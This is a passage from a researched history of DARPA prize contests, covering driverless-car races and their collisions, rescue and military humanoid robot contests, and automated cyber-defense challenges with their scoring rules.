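1. Skynet reached a junction first and began to turn. Its software had drawn the lane by joining GPS points with straight lines, which cut off part of the bend, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Small measurement errors kept making the path look blocked, so the car braked repeatedly.
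2. The software then registered an obstacle that did not exist. It treated the lane as blocked and backed the car toward the stop line.
3. Talos came up from behind. A bug had made its lane three meters too wide on the left, so it drove past the chase vehicle following Skynet when it should have waited.
4. Talos found no traffic coming from its left and set off around Skynet. Its software treated objects moving slower than three meters per second as stationary, so it made no prediction of where Skynet might go.
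5. Skynet's path now appeared clear, and it started forward at about 1.5 meters per second. Its software disregarded Talos, which was outside the lane it had drawn. The sensors on that side of the car gave no reading of speed.
6. Talos turned right to line up with its exit lane, which took it across the front of Skynet. It began an emergency stop about half a second before they touched.

Skynet and Talos collided at walking pace, were scraped, and both went on to finish. Fletcher and colleagues identified three main causes. First, the programs had difficulty deciding which sensor readings belonged to the same object, so Skynet detected an obstacle that was not there and Talos failed to recognize slow vehicles. Second, neither program anticipated what the other car was about to do. Third, both programs gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping clear of another vehicle.

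DARPA's own tests contributed to two of these weaknesses. Until June 2007, MIT's software tried to identify vehicles. During a DARPA visit that month, it briefly lost track of a car at a junction and took it for a new arrival when it reappeared, so MIT's car went out of turn. The team then stopped classifying vehicles and sorted objects only into moving and stationary ones. This worked better on most of the course, but it treated a slow or paused car like a wall. Both teams had also tuned their cars to get into lane quickly, because one qualifying test required them to merge in front of oncoming traffic. The road where they collided was one-way, so there was no oncoming traffic. Teams improve what the organizers test, as speech researchers had found with word error rates, and in this case that contributed to a crash.

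About ninety minutes earlier, Talos had hit Caroline, a car from the German team CarOLO, for a similar reason. Caroline was creeping forward, but Talos's software had classified it as stationary. Caroline dropped out soon afterwards, and Talos drove on.

The two universities published their joint analysis in a research journal within a year and invited other teams involved in the incidents to contribute or comment. MIT also put its race logs and the software for viewing them online. The article uses Cornell's logs throughout but offers no download of them. It is still an unusually open account of an accident, written by two rival teams that had no product to protect.

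### One failure per hundred miles

A team led by Ford engineers, with the parts maker Delphi and Honeywell, entered a pickup truck in 2007. Its own software fell behind schedule, so MIT, a competitor, shared its code and DARPA approved the arrangement. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, used the race results to estimate how often the robots failed. They assumed that failures happen at random and at a constant rate:

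chance of finishing = e^(−αx)

Here *α* is the number of failures per mile and *x* is the length of the course. Solving for the failure rate gives:

α = −ln(chance of finishing) / x

In 2005, 5 of 23 vehicles finished 132 miles, which implies about 0.012 failures per mile. In 2007, 6 of 11 finished 60 miles, which implies 0.010. Both rates are close to one failure every 100 miles. American drivers at the time had about one injury per 1.1 million miles and one death per 69 million. McBride and colleagues concluded that people were roughly ten thousand times better than the robots at avoiding minor accidents and perhaps a million times better at avoiding fatal ones.

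This back-of-the-envelope calculation has errors in both directions. It counts three finishers that needed human help as successes, and if they aren't counted that way, the 2007 failure rate doubles to about one every 46 miles. It also counts robots that stopped and didn't restart as failures, even though they injured nobody, so the comparison with human accidents makes the robots look worse than they were.

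The paper is more useful on emergency stops. Ford's team built its shutdown circuit from simple relays that did not depend on the truck's computers. In a qualifying run, the brake controller overheated and the truck rolled across a street and onto a lawn. DARPA's pause signal had no effect because it went through the failed controller, but the disable signal worked because it triggered the parking brake through the separate circuit.

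In the final, the truck stopped at a junction because it detected a nonexistent curb. It should have disregarded the curb after about 90 seconds, but engineers had made that timer ten times longer during testing and forgotten to reset it. DARPA disqualified the truck for excessive delay. McBride and colleagues also observed that companies risked liability and bad publicity by competing, while a university team that did badly was "just a bunch of students". The same risk makes a company less likely than a university to publish an account of its own crash.

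### The people

Google co-founder Larry Page watched the 2007 race in person. In 2009 he asked Thrun to start a driverless car project, and Thrun's first hires were all veterans of that race, according to New Equipment Digest (2017). They included Chris Urmson, who had led Carnegie Mellon's team, and Mike Montemerlo, who had written Stanford's software. Google later made the project a separate company, Waymo. Urmson later ran Aurora, Boss's software lead Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI with up to $1 billion from Ford, and Jesse Levinson of the Stanford team co-founded Zoox.

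This network is the best evidence that the races changed civilian industry. Larry Burns, General Motors' head of research in 2007, told New Equipment Digest that carmakers had expected the technology in the 2030s and that Google had brought it forward by at least ten years. He was a consultant to Waymo when he said this. DARPA's web page *Grand Challenge* credits the races with creating the mindset and research community that made fleets of driverless cars nearly certain. The hiring is documented, but Thrun already worked on robots at Stanford and might have built a similar team without the races. The races did bring the best candidates together in front of an employer and publicly rank their work.

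DARPA required the teams to publish their designs, but this openness ended once companies began investing in driverless cars. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that it had obtained trade secrets through Anthony Levandowski, a Stanford team member who had joined Google and then left to start a company that Uber bought. The companies settled in 2018.

### The spinning laser

Nearly all the hardware on the race cars was already on sale, and the main exception, according to McBride and colleagues, was a laser sensor developed by Team DAD (Digital Auto Drive). The team came from Morgan Hill, California, where its leaders, the brothers David and Bruce Hall, ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne. For the 2005 race they mounted 64 lasers on a rotating head that scanned in every direction. Their truck covered only 26 miles, but Velodyne went on to sell a commercial version of the sensor. It measured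 about a million points per second, enough to build a three-dimensional picture of the car's surroundings. By 2007 it was the main sensor on both Boss and the Ford truck, and Talos relied on it to detect obstacles.

DARPA reported in 2006 that Team DAD was looking for military customers. Civilian customers proved more important, and in 2016 Ford and the Chinese internet company Baidu together invested $150 million in Velodyne. By then Chinese companies had begun to make similar sensors. Velodyne sued two of them, Hesai and RoboSense, for patent infringement in 2019 and reached licensing agreements with them the following year, though the agreements don't establish who copied what. Velodyne merged with an American rival, Ouster, in 2023, while the Chinese firms came to lead the market for sensors in cars. In 2024 the Pentagon put Hesai on its list of companies it says work with China's military,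 which Hesai denies doing.

DARPA's race led directly to Velodyne's sensor, which the brothers built to compete. Velodyne's influence on its Chinese competitors is less certain, because carmakers' demand would have drawn in other manufacturers anyway, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle had carried a laser scanner twenty years before the race.

### Military uses

Oshkosh was the quickest to pursue military uses for its race technology. In January 2006, three months after its TerraMax finished the desert race, the company demonstrated the technology to the Army on a cargo truck designed to carry ammunition, fuel and water. Another supplier planned to use a miniature version of the stabilizer from Carnegie Mellon's laser in satellites and weapons. DARPA listed other possible uses, including border patrol, scout vehicles and targeting drones. It also parked the five vehicles that finished the race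 in the Pentagon's courtyard to win over officers who doubted that unmanned vehicles would work.

Even so, the armed forces fell far short of Congress's target for 2015, and their tanks and armored carriers still had crews. Commercial roads turned out to be the easier market because they have maps, lane markings and predictable surfaces. Urmson and colleagues had started working with Caterpillar on driverless mining trucks by 2009, and a column in Communications of the ACM expressed hope for devices that would help ordinary drivers avoid crashes.

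The military has since tried to buy the technology back. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the satellite image contests, looks for commercial self-driving systems that could cut the number of soldiers in a convoy. DARPA's RACER program develops vehicles that can cross rough country without maps, which the 1980s truck had struggled to do. Its manager, Stuart Young, told Smithsonian magazine that he wanted "robots out in front" so that more soldiers survive.

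### Did the safety habits last?

Companies could have adopted several practices from the races, including an independent way to stop the vehicle, a person watching every run, testing before a vehicle was allowed on the course, and public analysis of accidents. No study ties any company's later safety record to the races. The three cases that follow can show whether similar practices were in place, but they can't show that a company learned them from DARPA or forgot them.

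On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. MIT's team had described a similar fault in print, after its software lost track of a car in June 2007 and treated it as a new one.

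The investigators also found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own computer was driving. Uber's software was designed to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The only person in the car was looking at her phone. In the 2007 race, by contrast, a DARPA employee in a separate vehicle could stop each robot and had no other task. The board blamed the operator's inattention and Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor oversight of operators. Levandowski, the company's best-known link to the races, had left ten months before the crash.

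On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis.

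MIT and Cornell differed sharply from the companies, but they also had different incentives. Nobody was hurt in their 2007 collision, and neither university needed a permit or investors. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, so the public no longer depends entirely on a company's willingness to disclose them.

Waymo, the company with the closest ties to the races, has the best safety record. In a study published in 2025, its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Company figures through September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show a similar gap. Although the researchers work for Waymo, they used crashes that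 the company must report by law, and outsiders can check the counts.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the rate McBride and colleagues used, human drivers would cause about two deaths in 127 million miles, so one fatal crash more or less would greatly change the result. Averages can also hide specific faults. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, which no car had encountered in Victorville.

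## Rescue robot contests and humanoid robots

After the vehicle races, DARPA turned to robots that could do the work of an emergency crew. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and radiation made it dangerous for workers to reach valves and switches inside. Many Japanese people who knew of their country's work on humanoid robots asked why the machines couldn't help, according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2013). The robots weren't ready. In April 2012 DARPA announced the Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could work in places built for people. DARPA gave Fukushima as an example of where they might be useful, according to ROS (2012), the website of a free robot software project.

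Disaster relief is also a military job. DARPA's *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology* ties the contest to a Defense Department strategic plan that called on the armed forces to carry out humanitarian and relief operations. The contest could therefore easily meet the prize law's requirement of a potential military use without mentioning combat.

### From simulation to the finals

Teams could enter by building a robot or by writing software for one. DARPA paid seven groups to build robots, including Carnegie Mellon, Raytheon, two NASA centers and Schaft, a Japanese start-up. The software teams first competed in a simulator in June 2013. Twenty-six teams from eight countries controlled a virtual copy of Atlas, a humanoid made by the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. The robot had to drive a utility vehicle, walk over mud and rubble, and connect a hose and open a valve. The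 organizers ran each task five times. They delayed signals by half a second and capped the data in each run to imitate damaged networks in a disaster zone.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) scored highest, with 52 points. DARPA gave the top six teams funding and a real Atlas robot (DARPA, 2013). One of them, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, already had its own robot and gave up most of what it had won, so its Atlas went to a team led by Lockheed Martin. Like the 2007 vehicle race, the contest mixed prizes with ordinary funding.

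Schaft won the first physical round, the trials of December 2013 in Florida. DARPA made the finals, held in June 2015 in Pomona, California, harder by requiring robots to run on their own batteries and with poor communications with their operators. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that 12 American teams competed, along with 11 from Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Hong Kong. Each team had two one-hour attempts at eight tasks, and its better run counted. Three teams scored all eight points, so time decided their order.

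The winner was DRC-Hubo, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), which finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and earned $2 million. IHMC won $1 million with an Atlas, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue won $500,000 with CHIMP, a robot with legs and tank-like tracks. IEEE Spectrum described DRC-Hubo's winning run task by task:

| Task | What DRC-Hubo did | Approximate time |
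|---|---|---|
| Drive | steered a small vehicle around barriers without stopping | just over 1 minute |
| Get out | pulled itself up by the vehicle's frame and dropped out | under 4 minutes |
| Door | turned the knob while kneeling and rolled through | under 2 minutes |
| Valve | gave it two full turns, one more than necessary | 3 minutes |
| Wall | cut a circle with a drill | 11 minutes |
| Surprise | moved a plug from one socket to another | 13.5 minutes |
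| Rubble | pushed through the debris with its feet as a bulldozer blade | under 5 minutes |
| Stairs | climbed backwards with its upper body turned around | under 7 minutes |

DRC-Hubo had wheels on its knees, so it could kneel and roll where other robots had to balance on two feet. Jun Ho Oh, who led the team, didn't trust walking robots. He told IEEE Spectrum that if one thing goes wrong, "the result is catastrophic." He also said that DRC-Hubo was "nothing very special, just a humanoid robot." Its design suited a course with flat floors and light debris, but it might not suit a collapsed building.

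### Why the robots fell

IEEE Spectrum's compilation of falling robots drew 1.4 million views in a month, ten times as many as DARPA's own. Popular Science gave the harshest verdict in its headline, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, but the article also urged DARPA to hold another contest. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to explain what happened and compared their answers with the videos.

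The paper's writers had a personal reason to ask, because they belonged to WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon. Their two-legged Atlas robot stayed upright on both days. Carnegie Mellon's other entry, Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, fell even though it had been designed so that falling wouldn't be a concern. CHIMP's operators had gone for speed, while WPI-CMU's had gone for points and finished their first run about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. Some people therefore argued that CHIMP would have stayed up if it had gone slower.

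Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but all of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Operators needed months of practice to supervise the robots and still made mistakes under time pressure.

Software also caused failures. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU each had bugs that had survived simulation and long rehearsals on copies of the course. Routines that worked in the laboratory failed when conditions changed slightly. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimeters and fell as it stepped off the rough terrain. KAIST, which won, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with.

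The machines also broke down often. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and the team couldn't repair it without help. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, which ruined a plan to hold the drill with both hands.

Oddly, no robot held a stair railing or put a hand on a wall to cross rough ground. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that "even drunk people are smart enough to use nearby supports." Extra points of contact make a task physically easier, but they make the robot's movements harder to calculate, so engineers avoided them.

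WPI-CMU avoided falls partly by planning for mistakes. Its software estimated the forces on the robot and froze it when it seemed about to push itself over, giving the operator time to step in. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe this as a deliberate strategy to avoid failures that would need a person to go and help the robot. It resembles the emergency stop in the vehicle races, except that the team chose to use it and the robot could trigger it.

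*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Atkeson 2018) relies on reports that teams volunteered, so they could leave out embarrassing details. The investigators were also competitors whose own robot did well, and the paper acknowledges DARPA funding. But it lists their own team's bugs and bad decisions at length, and its overall judgment does not flatter DARPA. It concludes that, of the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU would have been useful in a real disaster where nobody could go in to rescue the robot, and that no robot in the contest could have coped with Fukushima.

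The paper also has the best evidence of how the contest affected the research agenda. Robot researchers had worked hard on helping machines recover from being pushed, but the robots in Pomona mostly caused their own falls. Researchers usually chose the conditions for their own videos, and most robots, including well-tested designs, did badly when DARPA chose the conditions instead. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that the field should put far more emphasis on reliability, but added that universities don't reward the last stretch of work that makes software dependable. Meanwhile, the driverless car industry, which grew out of DARPA's earlier races, was hiring any student who was good at perception and autonomy, and this drew talent away from the robotics contest.

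DARPA's scoring also had a drawback. Teams knew the type of valve, the door handle and the vehicle in advance, and had a fair idea of the surprise task. Most wrote a single plan for each job. Operators pointed out objects on a screen, and the robot did much of the rest. This was enough to score points, but it didn't produce a robot that could work out how to turn an unfamiliar valve.

### Gazebo

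The contest's most widely used product was probably its simulator, Gazebo. The program was already free and open source, but DARPA paid to adapt it to host a competition over the internet. Popular Science's *From DARPA, A Virtual Tool To Revolutionize Robotics* put the funding at $6 million over three years, more than the $3.5 million in prizes at the finals. The money let the Open Source Robotics Foundation, a nonprofit, assign ten full-time programmers to the job.

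A simulator calculates how a robot and its surroundings would move and what the robot's sensors would detect, so a team without a million-dollar humanoid can test its software on a virtual one. By 2015, the Gazebo simulator could simulate Atlas, with all its joints and sensors, at close to real speed on an ordinary desktop computer. Users could choose among four physics engines, the programs that calculate motion and contact.

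In Robohub's *DARPA's legacy* (2015), DARPA said it had planned from the start for the contest to leave behind simulation software as well as better hardware, and that it was already using the simulator Gazebo in a program on prosthetic hands. According to Gazebo (2015), the project's own retrospective, the robot soccer organization RoboCup and the student contest organizer FIRST had begun to use the simulator, at least experimentally. So had Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots, and entrants in Amazon's contest for robots that pick up objects. These claims come from the sponsor and the people it paid, but the users they name could have contradicted them.

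Entrants also used a lot of free software written by others, including libraries distributed through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common set of tools for building robot programs. Atkeson and colleagues thought this helped less than it seemed to, because general libraries usually make it easy to get mediocre results. Sharing software made it easier to enter the contests but did not make the robots reliable.

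### The Subterranean Challenge

In DARPA's next big robot contest, from 2018 to 2021, teams sent robots into tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves to make maps and find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. Teams scored a point for each object whose position they reported accurately enough. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants to simulate underground environments for robot testing* (2018) described the setting as too hazardous for human first responders. Soldiers searching tunnels face similar dangers.

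At the final in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021, CERBERUS, an international team built around several universities, tied with a team from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. CERBERUS won the $2 million prize on a tie-break. The team relied on walking robots from the Swiss company ANYbotics, alongside drones.

The contest also had a virtual competition, and DARPA again paid for an open-source testbed built with ROS and Gazebo. The foundation behind Gazebo, now called Open Robotics, credited the contest with the rapid development of Ignition, the software libraries that became the next generation of its simulator. Competitors could also use a public repository of simulated robots and equipment.

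Several companies linked to the contest sell to civilian or military buyers, but most of them are older than the contest. The University of Pennsylvania's team included two existing university spin-offs, Exyn Technologies and Ghost Robotics. Exyn sells mapping drones to mines and has worked for the US Air Force, and Ghost Robotics makes four-legged robots that have patrolled American air bases. In 2018, CSIRO researchers founded Emesent, which makes laser mapping equipment for mines. Field AI is more likely to be a spin-off of the contest. Its founder, Ali Agha, led the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's team, and the company sells software that lets robots navigate construction and industrial sites. For the others, the contest was probably a demanding test and good publicity rather than the reason they exist.

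### Google's purchases and the 2022 pledge

In December 2013 Google bought Schaft, which won DARPA's trials that month, and Boston Dynamics, which supplied the Atlas robot to other teams. Google said it would honor Boston Dynamics' existing military contracts but didn't intend to become a military contractor itself. Schaft, the favorite, dropped out of the contest in 2014. The sale left DARPA without access to an unusually good robot whose development it had funded.

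Google gained little from the purchases. It sold Boston Dynamics to the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2017, and Schaft closed soon afterwards. The carmaker Hyundai took control of Boston Dynamics in 2021. In October 2026 Boston Dynamics appointed Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI, as chief executive. Its humanoid robot, which became famous through a disaster contest, has found its first big market in factories. Pearl (2026) reports in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* that the company expects to manufacture humanoids on a large scale for Hyundai to use in industrial work.

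At an Army trade show in October 2021, Ghost Robotics displayed a robot dog with a rifle that another company had mounted on it. A year later, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. The signatories, which did not include Ghost Robotics, warned that arming robots that are "widely available to the public" would create new risks of harm (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

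The promise covers weapons, so a signatory can still sell an army a robot that carries supplies or inspects a building. No outside body enforces it. Gazebo's openness made it very useful to students and start-ups, but it also left Open Robotics without control over the software. Open Robotics wrote in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that its permissive licenses make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its software out of armed robots. It could only refuse to lend its own staff and expertise.

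Unitree's promise has had the hardest test. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers training in Cambodia showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back, and observers thought it looked like a Unitree model. The company said it didn't sell to the Chinese military. The observers and the company could both be right, since anyone can buy a robot through a dealer and bolt a gun to it. As far as outsiders can tell, the signatories have kept their narrow promise, but soldiers have still armed robots like theirs.

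Governments have since come to treat humanoids as a strategic technology. In August 2026 China held its World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots ran, boxed and danced. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War* (2026) reports that two days after the Games ended, the army's official newspaper called for faster transfer of such technology to military training grounds, which shows that a contest can interest an army without military sponsorship. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that in July the US Federal Communications Commission had banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids on security grounds, a move aimed at China. Nearly half the teams at DARPA's 2015 finals came from abroad, and import bans would make that kind of event harder to hold.

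### The Army's humanoid contest

Hepburn (2025), writing for the US Army in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, announced a search for "prototype militarized humanoids" that could work beside troops, rather than framing the contest around disaster response. The Army offered up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million in follow-on awards. Companies and nonprofits from other countries could enter.

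In the first round, applicants sent five-page papers, which officials judged on military usefulness, technical merit and maturity, among other criteria. They chose ten finalists from 103 submissions and paid each $25,000. Nine of the ten showed their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, in September 2026. The Army had planned to test entries within a small unit's combat mission. Its examples of possible tasks for a humanoid included guarding a checkpoint, clearing obstacles and fighting fires.

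Only one of the five winners, IHMC, built a complete humanoid, called Alex. The institute had come first in DARPA's virtual round in 2013 and second in the 2015 contest. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reported that Alex has armor and combines AI with human control. A company that had signed the 2022 pledge could also have built Alex, because armor isn't a weapon. The other four winners made two power systems, a fingertip sensor and software that turns a commander's instructions into robot actions.

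IHMC's move from valves and stairs to armor is the most direct evidence available, but it doesn't prove that DARPA's contest led there. The institute already had DARPA funding in 2013 and might have built a robot for the Army without the contest. The Army also didn't get what it asked for. Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, said that each requirement on its own was "beyond what is possible given the current state of the art." *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) quotes his example of a robot that runs 28 miles per hour, carries 50 pounds and operates for 24 hours.

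### The surgical robot contest

DARPA opened a contest for surgical robots in September 2026, with $3.5 million in prizes. The official page, DARPA's *Surgical*, begins with "large-scale combat operations or mass casualty events", in which there may be too few surgeons to save everyone. Teams from any country could apply until the end of October. They will attend a workshop in January 2027 and compete in March, before a joint technical review. DARPA wants robots that can work alongside a human surgeon, carry out critical steps alone and learn new tasks from a few examples.

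DARPA mentions the civilian benefit near the end, predicting "a profound impact on civilian healthcare", including better care in remote areas and in national emergencies. None of the three abilities that DARPA lists measures this predicted spillover. A contest designed for rural hospitals would probably also score cost and how well a nurse with little training could run the machine.

The overlap is still large, because surgeons stop bleeding in much the same way whether a bullet or a car crash caused it. The standard of success may differ more, since a robot that saves some of the wounded is better than nothing on a battlefield with no surgeon, but in a city with a trauma center it would have to do about as well as the people already there. A high score in March would therefore be a reason to begin civilian trials, but couldn't replace them.

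The Robotics Challenge scored robots on the civilian job itself, and the military gained whatever carried over. The surgical contest starts from a military need, and any civilian benefit would have to come from work on that need. Researchers who care about civilian uses can learn more from the surgical contest's scoring rules, once DARPA has settled them, than from the sentence about remote areas.

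### The case for and against humanitarian framing

Critics of military funding can argue that a rescue contest recruits people who would refuse to work on weapons, then passes their results to an army. DARPA's own presentations give this some support. In April 2015, two months before the finals, DARPA (2015) briefed a defense industry conference on its ground robots and listed the rescue contest under goals that included "Carrying the load to aid the warfighter". Critics could also point to the founders of Schaft, who left the University of Tokyo, which restricted military research, and started a company to enter the contest.

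Nobody seems to have asked the entrants whether they would have joined a contest for combat robots, so it is unclear how common such cases were. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon had no objection to military work. KAIST later faced a boycott over a weapons laboratory. In 2025, 103 applicants answered the Army's openly military call, though by then many more companies were making humanoid robots.

The charge of deception is weak because DARPA put its name on the contest and anyone could look up the agency's purpose. The rescue framing also shaped the work. Teams spent three years on doors, valves and stairs under human supervision, and no task involved finding or attacking an enemy. The Gazebo simulator was then used in student competitions and factories. If the same researchers had declined to take part, the Pentagon could have hired others, and the results might have been less open.

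Defenders of these contests go too far if they call the resulting technology safe. Members of the WPI-CMU team needed rubber gloves and two emergency stops before they could touch their robot, because of the risk of a 480-volt shock. Balance, grip and navigation are also useful to almost anyone, including an army that wants to send a machine into a building ahead of its soldiers. A humanitarian contest can steer research toward better problems for a few years and make the tools public, but it gives the researchers no say over who uses those tools later.

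## Contests for software that finds and fixes security flaws

DARPA has run contests for programs that find and fix security flaws in other software. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, take it over or read private data. About 25 years after the Morris worm led DARPA to fund CERT, people still found and repaired most flaws by hand, and a repair could take months. DARPA asked teams to automate this work in the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), and to do the same for software in everyday use in the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025).

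### Machines against machines

The Cyber Grand Challenge adapted capture the flag, a game that hackers play at conferences. Each team runs the same flawed programs, repairs its own copies and attacks everyone else's. In DARPA's version, computers played without human help. DARPA paid seven teams up to $750,000 each to enter, and anyone else could enter at their own expense. More than 100 teams registered, and 28 took part in the qualifying round of June 2015, when their machines had 24 hours to examine 131 programs. Four of the seven finalists had entered without DARPA funding, although one of the four came from the defense contractor Raytheon.

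The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest. The machines competed on an isolated test network, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. This limited the danger, because attacks on programs that existed only in the contest were useless against anyone else.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring rules, which they designed. In each of the final's 96 rounds, a team's score for each program was:

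score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well and how fast the team's copy still works. Security is 1 if any rival broke into the copy during the round and 2 if none did. Evaluation is 1 plus the share of rivals whose copies the team broke into. If a team's copy has an availability of 0.9, no rival breaks into it, and the team breaks into the copies of three of its six rivals, the team scores 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.7.

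The designers multiplied the three terms so that a team couldn't win by excelling at only one. In the qualifying round, where the security term could fall to zero, a machine that attacked without repairing anything scored nothing. The scoring in the final favored attackers more. Price and colleagues describe a two-team game in which one team does nothing. The other team's machine scores 4 if it attacks, whether or not it also repairs, and 2 if it only repairs or sits idle.

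Installing a repaired copy of a program also cut a team's availability for that program to zero for that round, which imitated the disruption of taking a service offline. If rivals attacked a flawed copy in every round, leaving it alone earned 1 point a round, while repairing it earned nothing in the first round and 2 points in each later round. The repaired copy matched the flawed copy's total in the second round and passed it in the third. If nobody attacked, the repair lost the team 2 points. A team could therefore score higher by leaving a flaw alone until a rival had found it.

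To score an attack in the final, a machine had to gain some control over a rival's program or extract secret data from it. These tasks represented taking over a computer and stealing from it. One team also designed its attacks to slow down rivals' programs, because teams lost points for slowness. DARPA's stated aim was automated defense, but its scoring gave teams good reason to build machines that could attack.

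ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company, won the $2 million first prize in August 2016 with a machine called Mayhem. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that Mayhem led for most of the tournament and won despite crashing more than halfway through. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in the human capture the flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

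Reuters (2016) put DARPA's spending on the contest at $55 million, more than twice the cost of the two desert races together. ForAllSecure had grown out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon, so the contest rewarded an existing line of work, as the face recognition tests had. The third-place team, Shellphish from the University of California, Santa Barbara, published its whole system, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps a public archive of data and tools. But the machines were built to handle programs for an operating system that nobody else used, and DARPA didn't hold a similar contest for seven years.

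### Real projects and commercial models

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a civilian agency that funds health research. Entrants worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organizers picked projects that matter to infrastructure and health care, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which displays network traffic. Such projects often have little money and few maintainers.

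The entrants could also use large language models, which didn't exist in 2016. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their models, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft gave credits for its Azure cloud computers during the semifinal, and its staff advised the organizers and teams. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), puts the prize money at $29.5 million, while Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts it at $30.5 million.

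In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the final. They had access to the organizers' database and the code of all seven finalists. They include members of the winning team, two other teams and the company that ran the event, so they were partly assessing their own work, but they are frank about failures, including the winner's.

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final. In the semifinal, a system got credit for a repair, or patch, only if it had also proved that the flaw existed. This penalized systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so the organizers changed the rule for the final and tested each patch against the proofs from every team.

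After three rehearsals, the scored round began in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours without human help. It had 48 scored tasks drawn from 24 projects, with 63 planted flaws. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't have memorized the answers during training. Eight tasks had no planted flaws, so a system could score on them only by finding a real flaw that nobody had reported. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computers and $50,000 on language models.

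The systems differed a good deal, but most of them worked roughly like this:

1. The system compiles the project and reads its code, or concentrates on the latest change if the task is about one.
2. It searches for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. It may also ask a language model where the code looks wrong.
3. It produces a proof, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
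4. A language model works out the cause and writes a patch.
5. The system rebuilds the project with the patch, tries the proof again and runs the project's own tests.
6. It submits the proof and the patch, with a note linking them.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists malicious patches, attacks on the contest's own computers and "phoning home" (software secretly contacting its makers) among the grounds for disqualification. The rules protected the contest, and the ban on malicious patches also protected anyone who might later use the code.

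### How the scoring worked

The organizers tried to score each entry by the time it would save a developer. A proof that a flaw existed was worth up to 2 points, and a patch up to 6. A system could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another tool was genuine. It could earn up to 7 for linking a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw, but could lose 7 for linking them wrongly, since a confusing report wastes the most time.

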